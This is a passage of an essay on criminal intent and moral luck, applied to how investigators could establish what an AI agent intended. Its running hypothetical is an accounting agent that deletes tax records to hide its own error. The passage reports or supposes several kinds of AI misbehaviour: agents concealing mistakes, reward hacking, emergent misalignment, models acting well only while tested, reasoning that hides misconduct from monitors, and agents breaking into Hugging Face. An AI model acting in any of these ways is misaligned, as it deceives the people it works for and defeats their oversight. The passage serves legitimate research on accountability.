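The Code's defences follow the same logic. It abolishes a defence based on one kind of impossibility, so someone who buys goods they wrongly believe are stolen can be guilty of an attempt. But it accepts abandonment as a defence, because a clerk who sets out to destroy the records and then voluntarily gives up the plan has shown less of the propensity that worried the drafters.

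The philosopher David Lewis observes in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* that we usually punish attempts much more severely if they succeed, and that it is hard to find any rationale for this. He means completed attempts, in which the offender does everything he planned and only luck decides whether he succeeds. Leniency is easier to explain when the offender stopped halfway.

A criminal attempt requires an intention to commit the offence, so a clerk who recklessly skips the backup check but luckily causes no harm is not guilty of one. Legislators can fill this gap by prohibiting particular risky acts, as they do with drunk driving. A developer who required intent when deciding which of an AI's near misses to investigate would overlook all the merely careless ones.

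### Moral luck and Lewis's lottery

Drunk driving laws make the penalty depend heavily on luck. In *Crime and punishment*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008) describes two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from a Massachusetts bar and skid on the icy road. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits and kills a girl, and faces between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. It seems unfair to punish equally bad driving so differently, but a $250 fine for killing a child also seems wrong, as does a long prison sentence for hitting a tree.

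The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams called this problem moral luck in two 1976 papers. Nagel started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Neither driver controls whether a child is playing beside the road, so on this principle Hal and Peter are equally guilty. But luck also affects whether people ever face a serious temptation, and what temperament they bring to it. If we discount everything that luck affects, almost nothing is left to judge. Nagel doubted that the problem had a solution.

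Williams was more interested in how the driver himself feels. He imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly tell the driver that he is not to blame, but they would think less of him if he accepted this too easily. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. It helps to explain why someone might owe an apology, or even compensation, for a harm he is not to blame for.

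Nagel's point about temptation is less of an obstacle when the defendant is an AI system. An agent that has never made an error worth hiding may be just as willing to destroy records as the one that tried to. A developer can test this by giving the agent an error to hide on a copy of the file server and watching what it does, whereas a court can't put a human defendant through a temptation he happened to escape.

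Lewis tried to show that the difference in sentences could be fair. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort, but one hits and the other misses. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, breaks his argument into three steps: each man enters a lottery by firing, chance decides whether his bullet hits, and the man whose bullet kills gets the harsher penalty. Since both men ran the same risk of that penalty, Lewis suggests that in one sense the law has treated them equally.

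The obvious reply is that equal risks don't make equal punishments. One of two equally guilty men still spends many more years in prison than the other, which is hard to accept for someone who thinks punishment should match guilt. *Punishment lottery*, the notes for another class in the same Pomona College course, offers the partial defence that people who lose a lottery can't complain that it was unfair, because they chose to buy a ticket. But it also describes Lewis as ambivalent about his own argument.

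Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare discuss whether such a lottery would serve the purposes of punishment. A pure lottery would lock some dangerous people up permanently and release others at once, while equal sentences would release all of them after a fairly long term. Which policy would prevent more crime is an open empirical question. According to the notes, the effect on deterrence is also an open question, since nobody knows whether a small chance of a severe sentence discourages people more than a near-certain moderate one.

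The lottery makes little sense for AI agents. Suppose two copies of one agent delete records to hide their mistakes, and only one of the two firms using them has a second backup, so the other loses its records. The developer has to correct every copy in use, so it would be pointless to retrain only the one that happened to cause a loss. A lottery is easier to defend as a way of deciding what the developer pays, because a developer that pays for every loss its agents cause has a reason to prevent them, even if it pays nothing for near misses.

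### How people judge the four cells

Cushman tested whether people apply different standards to different questions. Volunteers recruited through a website read short stories that independently varied whether a person believed she would cause harm, whether she wanted to, and whether the harm occurred. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She does or doesn't think the heat will burn his hand, she does or doesn't want it to, and he is burned or happens to let go in time. Each volunteer read eight stories and answered the same question about each on a seven-point scale. Each experiment had 160 people per question, and the first three experiments had 1,120 people in total.

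He then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each fact explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether anyone was hurt barely affected judgments of wrongness but substantially affected blame and punishment. Even for punishment, belief and desire together counted for more than three times as much as the harm. The percentages describe averages for each story, which hide disagreement between volunteers, and they might change if the injuries were worse than burned hands and broken ankles.

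In a third experiment, the harm always occurred, but sometimes by another route. In one story, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time, then picks up a different hot piece and burns himself. Participants placed less blame on someone who had tried and failed to cause harm in these stories than when nobody was hurt. Wrongness ratings showed no comparable change. Cushman concluded that people use two separate processes. In one they start with a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other they start with an action and consider what the person was thinking. If an injury has another cause, people using the first process don't hold the failed attacker responsible for it. By analogy, people might place less blame on an agent that tried and failed to destroy the tax records if a fire destroyed them the next day, although its attempt would be just as alarming.

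Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, a review of when people consider mental states in moral judgment, cite Cushman's experiments to support the claim that judgments of wrongness depend chiefly on what the person wanted and believed. They also warn that outcomes can influence what people infer about someone's state of mind. An investigator who knows that the records are gone may therefore infer malice from a log that would otherwise suggest only carelessness. A firm could guard against this by having someone assess the log before they learn what happened to the records.

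All the characters in Cushman's stories were human. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave dozens of scenarios to 5,904 people in the United States. They randomly assigned people to read about either a human or a machine performing the same action, with 150 to 200 people in each condition. Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong the action was. Hidalgo and colleagues converted the ratings to scales from 0 to 1 and fitted this equation separately for humans and machines:

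W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI + η + ε

W is wrongness, H is perceived harm and I is perceived intention. The product HI lets intention matter more when the harm is greater. The term η adjusts for participants who are generally harsh or lenient, and ε is the remaining error. Without η, the coefficients were as follows.

| | Harm (B₁) | Intention (B₂) | Harm × intention (B₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |
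| Machine actions | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |

In an accident, where intention (I) is zero, raising harm from its minimum to its maximum adds 0.35 to the predicted wrongness of a machine's action but only 0.18 to that of a human's. When harm is at its maximum, going from wholly unintentional to fully intentional adds 0.35 for a human (0.513 minus 0.163) and about 0.14 for a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues sum this up by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The numbers support a weaker version of this claim, since intention still makes harmful machine actions look worse.

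In the study's car accident scenarios, a tree fell in front of a car or a person jumped into its path. Participants excused a human driver more readily than a self-driving car, and even rated the self-driving car's action as more intentional. But in scenarios about biased hiring or school admissions, they judged humans more harshly than machines.

Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that the equation treats harm and intention as fixed inputs, although participants' ratings of both changed depending on whether they read about a human or a machine. They call this a "heroic" assumption, one that even its users would consider untrue. Outcome also means something slightly different in this study than in the table of four cells. A high harm rating means that an action seemed harmful compared with others in very different scenarios. It doesn't isolate what happens when the same action turns out badly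 by chance.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) did isolate this, and found a different pattern. In its story, Jarvis spreads a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people online and kept 513 after excluding inattentive ones, about 43 for each of the twelve versions.

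Whether Jarvis was a robot, a human or a company, knowledge was the only factor with a substantial effect on judgments of wrongness or blame. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the human did. They did not prefer the more cautious statement that the robot "had information", even when they could choose it. But people blamed the robot less when residents fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. The evidence for this effect is thin, because the difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't. There is firmer evidence that people blamed the robot less than the human or the company when residents fell ill.

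The researchers' favoured explanation is that once someone has been hurt, people look past the robot for a human who is really responsible. They warn that if robots learn from human blame, a robot that receives less blame when its risks end badly might learn to prefer the riskier choice.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Hidalgo and colleagues left participants to guess how intentional a machine's action was, whereas Stuart and Kneer told them what the robot knew. People may judge machines by outcomes partly because they don't know what the machine was trying to do, and switch to its state of mind when someone tells them. Neither study tested this directly, and one story about fertiliser is too little evidence to settle it.

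Experiments of this kind cannot show which standard is right. Hidalgo and colleagues say their book is about how people judge machines, not how they should. If most people excuse a human driver but not a self-driving car for hitting someone who jumped into the road, that may be a prejudice worth correcting. The findings are still useful to a court or regulator that wants the public to accept its decisions. They also suggest asking "was this wrong?" and "what should happen now?" separately, since people asked only one may weigh the outcome very differently from people asked only the other.

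### Whether purpose predicts what an AI system does next

Wootton's preventive view and the *Model Penal Code*'s concern with propensity both assume that the reason for an act helps predict what the person will do next. If that is also true of AI systems, a harmless attempt gives a developer an early warning. Two experiments have tested something close to this by training language models on the same kind of act with and without an innocent purpose.

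In a study published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples. In these examples, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant supplied code with security holes, unasked and without warning. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions were reworded to suggest a coding task.

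As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's insecure code the same and changed only the user's request, which now gave a legitimate purpose for the insecure code, such as showing students what to avoid. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching version was harmless because the assistant's behaviour made sense without malicious intent.

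Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in November 2025, in a setting closer to the training of commercial models. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading to earn a high score instead of doing the task. Models that learned to do this also became misaligned in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues report that this broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90% when the instructions during training said that such hacks were allowed. Permission seems to have changed what the models learned from the hack, much as taking a car becomes borrowing it when the owner agrees.

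In both experiments, the researchers changed the stated purpose of an act while keeping the act much the same, and the models' later behaviour changed. But the researchers did not measure any intention inside the models. The purpose was in the instructions, and the models may have learned only which kind of character usually writes such code or cheats on such tests. This may not matter much for prediction, since a model that has learned to play a malicious character is dangerous whether or not it has intentions in the human sense.

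A larger difficulty in applying these results to an incident investigation is that Betley and colleagues trained a model on bad acts and looked at what followed, while an investigator sees one bad act and has to guess at the training or character behind it. Suppose the accounting firm's agent writes a payroll script with a security hole, and someone repairs it before any intruder finds it. Nobody has lost anything, so a judgment by outcome gives the developer no reason to look further. If an employee had asked for a flawed script to use in staff training, there would be little to worry about. If the agent wrote bad code by mistake, the developer should improve the agent's coding. But if the agent planted the hole deliberately, the experiments give the developer good reason to check its work on unrelated jobs, including the tax records. The script would look the same in the last two cases,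 so telling them apart requires evidence of the agent's intent.

The experiments make this inference plausible but don't show how reliable it is. Betley's misaligned GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to about 80% of the ordinary questions, so a few good answers after an incident are weak evidence that a model is aligned.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that an innocent purpose protects a model less than the original experiment suggested. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version of the insecure code, and almost none of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. When they added phrases about preparing class materials to the questions, like those in its training examples, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, and GPT-4o showed no clear effect, with only 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

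In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that allowed it. When later given the same instruction, the models produced misaligned answers on other subjects. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 6.3% of the time when its training examples contained only the final answers, and 3.1% when they also contained written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think the reasoning helped because it supplied an innocent explanation, such as that the user wanted a wrong answer. This is further evidence that the apparent reason for an act affects what a model learns from it, although some misalignment remained even without a malicious reason.

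Ordinary remedies can also conceal misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in the format of a computer program. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier found that safety training on chat-like conversations eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

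A developer who asks the accounting agent general questions about honesty after a harmless attempt to hide an error could therefore clear it by mistake. It would be safer to repeat the original job with the same instructions and another error that the agent could hide.

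## Establishing what an AI system intended

Suppose the developer repeats the original job fifty times and the agent deletes the folder in thirty of the runs. The developer still doesn't know why, because an agent that wants to hide an error and one that always picks the biggest folder could produce the same count. To tell them apart, the developer needs a definition of intention that fits a machine and evidence that this agent meets it.

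Regulators cannot enforce some prohibitions without a definition of intent that applies to AI. American law defines spoofing, a form of market manipulation, as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. A spoofer places a large order so that other traders think demand has risen, profits from their reaction, and then cancels. Honest traders cancel orders too, so whether an order is spoofing depends on why the trader placed it, and under the regulator's guidance recklessness is not enough. If a bank trains an algorithm to make money and the algorithm cancels nearly every order, the cancellation rate alone does not show that it was spoofing, because it may place each order to have it filled and cancel only when prices move.

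### The counterfactual test

Formal definitions of intention rely on a counterfactual test. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) holds, roughly, that a person who performs an action intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to whether the outcome occurred.

They work out what he would have done by assuming that he maximises expected utility. For each action, he multiplies how much he values each possible result by how likely he thinks it is, and adds up the products. He then chooses the action with the highest total. Applying the definition to an AI agent therefore requires knowing what the agent believes its actions cause, how likely it thinks each result is, and how much it values each one.

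Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition but turn the test round. They leave the action's effect alone and give the same effect to an alternative. An agent that chose action a over a′ intended to cause outcome o if guaranteeing that a′ would also cause o makes a′ just as good for the agent. With EU for expected utility, this is

EU(a) > EU(a′), but EU(a′ with o guaranteed) ≥ EU(a).

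In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

This simple version fails when someone acts for several reasons. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice giving to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. No single benefit would persuade her to give, so keeping the money would not be just as good even if she were guaranteed one of them, and the simple test implies that she intended none of them. In their second version, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good. That set includes all three benefits but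 not the charity's newsletter, which she also starts receiving.

The third version of the test deals with luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive but the submarine happens to sail into the mines anyway, the spy got what he wanted but did not intentionally cause it. The test therefore guarantees the outcome only in circumstances where the action would have caused it.

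### The test applied to the deleted records

All the numbers in this example are invented. The agent can delete the folder or leave it alone, and free disk space is worth 10 points to it. Three versions of the agent differ in how they value the loss of the client's records and how likely they think it is:

- The concealing agent values the loss at +50, because it hides the earlier error. It puts the chance that deletion will destroy the records at 0.9, since the firm may have another backup.
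- The knowing agent values the loss at −1 and puts the chance at 0.99.
- The reckless agent also values the loss at −1, but puts the chance at 0.3.

For the concealing agent, deletion is worth 10 + (0.9 × 50) = 55. The table gives the same calculation for each agent. It also gives the value of leaving the folder alone if some of the effects of deletion would happen anyway, with the same probability as if the agent had chosen deletion.

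| Agent | Delete | Leave | Leave, but space is freed anyway | Leave, but records are lost anyway | Leave, but both happen anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing | 55 | 0 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Knowing | 9.01 | 0 | 10 | −0.99 | 9.01 |
| Reckless | 9.7 | 0 | 10 | −0.3 | 9.7 |

The concealing agent would not care whether it deleted the folder only if the disk space would be freed and the records lost anyway. Losing the records is part of its reason for deleting the folder, so it intended the loss. The other two agents would have no reason to delete the folder if the disk space would be freed anyway. The loss of the records is not part of their reasons, so they did not intend it.

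The second version of the test matters here because an investigator using the simple version would compare 45 with 55 and clear the concealing agent of intending the loss just because gaining disk space was also one of its goals.

The test does not separate the knowing agent from the reckless one. They differ in the probability they assigned to the loss, and no fixed number divides knowledge from recklessness. The test also does not show how far either agent's values are from the firm's. If the firm values the loss at −200, a deletion with a 0.3 chance of causing it is worth 10 − 60 = −50 to the firm. An agent that knew this and was trying to do what the firm wanted would have left the folder alone or checked the backup.

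Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately from intention. For an outcome φ, they start with how much more likely the agent thought φ was under its chosen action a than under an alternative a′:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ given a) − Pr(φ given a′)).

They then reduce the figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more. Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, deserves little blame for Tom's death, though he could certainly have prevented it. The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

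δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N,

where c is the cost of an action, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. Suppose the reckless agent could have removed all risk with a backup check that costs 1 point, and N is 10. Its blameworthiness relative to checking is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Relative to leaving the folder alone, which takes no effort, it is 0.3, and the overall degree is the larger of the two.

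By this measure the knowing agent scores 0.99 and the concealing agent only 0.9, because the concealing agent was less sure of success. Anyone who thinks malice makes an act worse would rank them the other way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness, intention and causation as separate ingredients of moral responsibility, so they don't need blameworthiness to capture malice, but a developer who used only the blameworthiness score would miss it.

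Ward and colleagues fault the earlier definition of intention for implying that an agent can intend outcomes it does not believe it can influence. Under their own definition, an agent that intentionally causes an outcome must be a cause of it in its own picture of the world. They also prove that intention is possible only where the decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect the agent's utility. The same condition determines where an agent can have an instrumental goal, which is something it pursues because it helps with something else. A robot that fetches coffee and resists being switched off on the way intends to stay on, even if nobody gave it that goal.

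### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

Criminal law counts more than this as intention. Ward and colleagues check their definition against Ashton's requirements for a definition of machine intent. Ashton worked from English criminal law and defined three kinds of intention.

An agent has direct intent if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. One way to establish the aim is to ask whether the agent would have chosen a different action if this one could not have produced the result. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill if he hits. An agent also intends the steps necessary to achieve its final aim. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

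Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent does not want but regards as almost certain. The usual example is someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance and knows that the passengers will die if it explodes. Bob has oblique intent towards Alice's car, and the knowing agent has it towards the tax records. Ward and colleagues' definition of intent leaves out oblique intent, as they acknowledge. Anyone who uses their test to apply an English statute would therefore acquit some defendants whom a jury could convict.

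Ashton's definition of oblique intent measures how certain a result is if the agent achieves its aim. A bomb that works only half the time is not practically certain to kill anyone, which creates a difficulty under the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge. But the bomber knows that the passengers will die if his plan succeeds, and that is enough for oblique intent. The definition exempts an agent whose purpose is to prevent the result. A robot surgeon that operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery, but will certainly die without it, does not obliquely intend the death.

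An agent has ulterior intent if it is now committed to doing something later if a certain condition arises, and would intend the result at that point. An accounting agent that will destroy records whenever someone announces an audit has ulterior intent today, even if nobody ever announces one.

A developer can test for this in software more easily than a court can in a person, by telling a copy of the system that it will be audited. But the definition sets no minimum for how likely the condition must be, and a sufficiently strange instruction may cause harmful behaviour in a language model that never misbehaves in ordinary use. Almost every model could therefore meet the literal definition for some harmful behaviour. A developer would do better to consider conditions that the agent is reasonably likely to encounter.

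### Whether to attribute intentions to AI at all

Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, and that courts should not look for intentions inside a machine. They would hold the people responsible for an AI program to an objective standard, even where a human actor's liability would depend on purpose, knowledge or recklessness. If a legal rule still requires an intention, they would have courts presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts already apply objective standards and ascribe intentions when they cannot know what someone was thinking, or when the defendant is a company.

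One argument for treating programs more strictly than people is that subjective standards mainly protect liberty. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because an easier test would deter people from public debate. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, when it required prosecutors to show that the defendant had some understanding that his statements were threatening. This reasoning does not extend to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and is not deterred by the prospect of a lawsuit.

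This argument is convincing about the program but less so about its developer, who pays the damages and may respond by preventing the model from discussing living people at all. Ayres and Balkin consider readers' interest in what a model writes, but answer that defamation law does not excuse a malicious lie just because listeners might like to hear it. That answer does not cover accurate statements that a nervous developer might suppress along with the false ones. They reduce this problem by choosing reasonable care over strict liability for most of these cases.

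A different drawback of the presumption of intent is that an engineer could not learn from the verdict what to repair. The knowing and reckless agents could foresee the loss of the tax records, and a careful clerk in the negligent agent's place would have foreseen it. Under the presumption, all three intended the loss, just as the concealing agent did. This would not affect the client's compensation.

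Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose without making the system a legal person or deciding whether it is conscious. The human or company behind it remains liable. They cite Ayres and Balkin's article as an example of refusing to recognise machine intention because machines lack minds, but argue that courts have never treated intent as simply a fact about someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the owner said he had been joking, because his words and conduct reasonably suggested otherwise. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds.

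They propose that courts weigh five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for example if its users are children

A system might meet the threshold for intent in tort but not in criminal law. On this view, criminal courts should not attribute intent to the machine at all, because they cannot meaningfully blame or punish it, and should instead look for recklessness in the people who released it.

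The two positions are closer than Gervais and Nay suggest. Both keep liability with people, and Ayres and Balkin are willing to ascribe an intention when the law needs one. The main difference is that Gervais and Nay want courts to examine how the system behaved, whereas a presumption makes this unnecessary. But only the first two of Gervais and Nay's factors are evidence of what a system was aiming at. If nobody can explain a model, or a child was using it, that does not make the model more likely to have aimed at the harm. These are reasons to hold the developer responsible despite uncertainty about the aim, and calling the result "intentional" hides that uncertainty.

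Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers introduced four kinds of failure: missing software, file permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent rarely just repeated a failed command, and it never substituted a different goal, even when it gave up. It succeeded more often with all four kinds at once than in the mildest trials, apparently because it abandoned its first approach and started again, sometimes in another programming language. In the second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a hundred software licences. They reached agreement every time, and they invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

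This is good evidence that agents can pursue an assigned goal flexibly, and courts infer purpose from such persistence in people. But it does not help much with the tax records, where the question is which of several possible goals explains one act. In the server experiment, the goal was already known because the researchers had set it. Gervais and Nay note that the tests were artificial and do not represent all AI systems. They also report that Claude Code, an AI programming tool, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, which is a reason for someone else to repeat them.

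### Functional intentionality and operational agency

Two other papers from 2026 propose more structured methods. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, define functional intentionality as a pattern of behaviour that resembles intentional action, whether or not the system is conscious. An evaluator would set the system planning tasks, work that requires several tools, and interruptions, then score it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions. They are purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V, acting without a prompt), temporal commitment (T, keeping to a plan over time) and coherence (C). The overall score is the average:

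FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5.

Scores below 1 put a system at level 0, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0, or level 3. They would then require a lawyer to approve important clauses. Developers could lower a system's level by limiting its memory or how far ahead it plans.

The score measures how capable a system is of organised goal pursuit, not which goal it pursued on a particular occasion, so the concealing agent and a loyal one could both reach level 3. Equal weighting can also hide a serious weakness in one dimension. A system that scores 4 on every other dimension and 0 on foresight averages 3.2, which is still level 3, although it anticipates nothing and could hardly intend a distant result. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as an unvalidated proposal. They warn that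 human scorers may disagree and that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts with a harm that has already happened and works back to the people responsible. It would infer intent from a system's goal-directedness, foreseeability from its ability to predict outcomes, and the standard of care from its safety features. Evidence of goal-directedness would come from the reward function that scored the system's behaviour in training, the objective it optimises, or the examples used to fine-tune it. A reward for getting round copyright protection would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe, while a reward for keeping users engaged "at all costs" might suggest recklessness or negligence.

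The five cases analysed with this method include a self-driving car collision, a biased hiring algorithm and algorithmic price-fixing. The analyses are legal rather than experimental, and do not show that different investigators would reach the same answer.

Goal-directedness in this sense is better evidence about the developer than about the system. Christiano warns against equating a system's motive with its training objective. A developer may reward an agent for tidy accounts and end up with one that hides mistakes, because hidden mistakes also look tidy. The reward function would then show that the developer wanted something innocent. Mukherjee and Chang would probably accept this, since they are interested in the human choices behind the machine, but their method cannot establish whether the agent was hiding its error.

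### Evidence of what the agent was trying to do

The judge at the original trial in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside to see his intent. They had to infer it from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Someone investigating an AI agent has the same kinds of evidence, but can also rerun the event and examine some of the system's internal workings.

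Rerunning the event with one fact changed is the closest practical equivalent to the counterfactual test. In the first variation, the developer moves the traces of the bookkeeping error from the client's folder to another one. In the second, the developer frees plenty of disk space beforehand. If the agent was hiding its error, it should leave the client's folder alone in the first variation but might still delete it in the second. If it only wanted space, it should do the reverse. Suppose it deletes the folder in 60% of the runs with nothing changed, 5% of those without the traces, and 55% of those with ample space. These figures, also invented, would be strong evidence of concealment.

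Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a more formal method of this kind for analysing harms after they occur. It uses two measures, which he calls agency and the intention quotient, and generates counterfactual versions of the event as further evidence. The method requires a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings, which is easier to build for a car approaching a pedestrian than for an office file server.

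Ward and colleagues prove that intentions inferred from behaviour match those defined by beliefs and values if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it always makes the best choice for its own goals when circumstances change. Real agents don't always do this, so behavioural tests can mislead. Suppose a developer moves traces out of a folder and reruns an agent to see whether it deleted the folder to conceal them. A concealing agent that doesn't notice the traces have gone will still delete the folder and look innocent. An agent may also recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Moving the traces also makes the folder slightly smaller, which could affect the agent's choice, so the developer should repeat the run after moving unrelated files of the same size instead.

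Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent deleted a folder after writing that it should do so before anyone found an error, the log may almost settle what it intended. Findings up to 2026 support reading such reasoning but not relying on it. People who read it catch misconduct that they would miss by watching only the agent's actions. However, models sometimes leave out considerations that demonstrably changed their answers, and developers who penalise a model for suspicious reasoning may teach it to write innocent reasoning while still misbehaving. An incriminating passage is therefore much stronger evidence of guilt than the absence of one is of innocence. Investigators can consider the reasoning together with the conduct, as the evaluation organisation METR did when it concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly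 to want to understand how a test was scored.

Looking inside the model is most promising for questions about knowledge. Gervais and Nay cite research suggesting that some advanced systems build internal representations of features of the outside world. If researchers could identify the pattern of activity that represents "this backup is incomplete", they could check whether it was present when the agent deleted the folder. That would help distinguish a reckless agent from a negligent one, which never considered the risk. The pattern's presence would not be enough to show purpose, because an agent can represent a fact without acting on it. Researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the agent behaved differently. Some systems also learn which action to take without predicting its results, so there may be no forecast to find.

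The agent's explanation after the event is the weakest evidence. If the developer opens a new session and asks why it deleted the folder, the model may have nothing to go on except the log the developer is reading, and will produce a plausible account of it. An agent that destroyed records to hide an error may also lie about doing so. A confession is not conclusive either, since a model may agree with an accusation because it has learned to agree with users. Self-reports can still suggest what to test. If the agent says it took the folder for a duplicate, the developer can rename the folder and run the job again.

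The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on what it will do with the answer. A moderate suspicion of concealment justifies withdrawing the agent from work on irreplaceable files, because doing so does little harm if the suspicion proves wrong. Announcing that a competitor's model destroys evidence would require much more than a moderate suspicion.

### How well people sort human mental states

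Courts never reach certainty, so AI investigators should not judge this evidence by that standard. Under the *Model Penal Code*, jurors typically have to infer whether a defendant acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, and their answer can change both the offence and the sentence. In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people can make this inference.

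In the study by Shen and colleagues, people were very good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but could not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct (Justia Verdict, *Why Can't Jurors Distinguish Knowing From Reckless Misconduct*, 2012). According to ABA Journal's *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds*, the researchers thought their results "largely validate the MPC approach to culpability". But they suggested that legislators might improve jury instructions, redefine the two categories, or merge them, perhaps only in homicide cases, where the difference can have dramatic consequences.

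Jurors at a trial generally give a yes-or-no answer rather than sorting cases into categories. *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, another study of lay people, investigates whether they understand "knowingly" and "recklessly" differently depending on which other terms they contrast them with. If they do, some of the confusion might come from how the choice is presented.

Knowledge and recklessness may be hard to tell apart because of what observers can see, even if the distinction itself is sound. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, by Jones, Montague and Yaffe, describes an experiment that used brain scans and a machine-learning algorithm to look for differences between mental states that matter in criminal law. It reports that knowing and reckless brain states differ and that the order in which people received information mattered, though it attaches many cautions to the result. A comparable difference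 might exist inside an AI agent and be easier to study there, because researchers can repeat the same decision thousands of times.

Until someone finds it, a firm that classifies incidents with AI agents has little reason to separate knowledge from recklessness. In the invented example, 0.99 and 0.3 are easy to tell apart, but a real log is more likely to contain a phrase like "the backup may not have finished". The firm could use one category for every agent that recognised a serious risk of loss and went ahead. It would lose little, because recklessness is already enough for guilt under a statute that does not specify a mental state. Purpose should remain a separate category, since people reliably recognise it in others and the developer can test for it by changing what the agent stands to gain.

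## Establishing what a developer intended or knew

Proving that an agent acted on purpose does not prove that its developer did. If the accounting agent destroyed the tax records to hide an error, perhaps nobody at the company that trained it wanted this or even thought of it. A court judging the developer has to examine its employees' states of mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and datasets, and no OpenAI employee appears to have wanted them to.

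### How courts find a state of mind in a company

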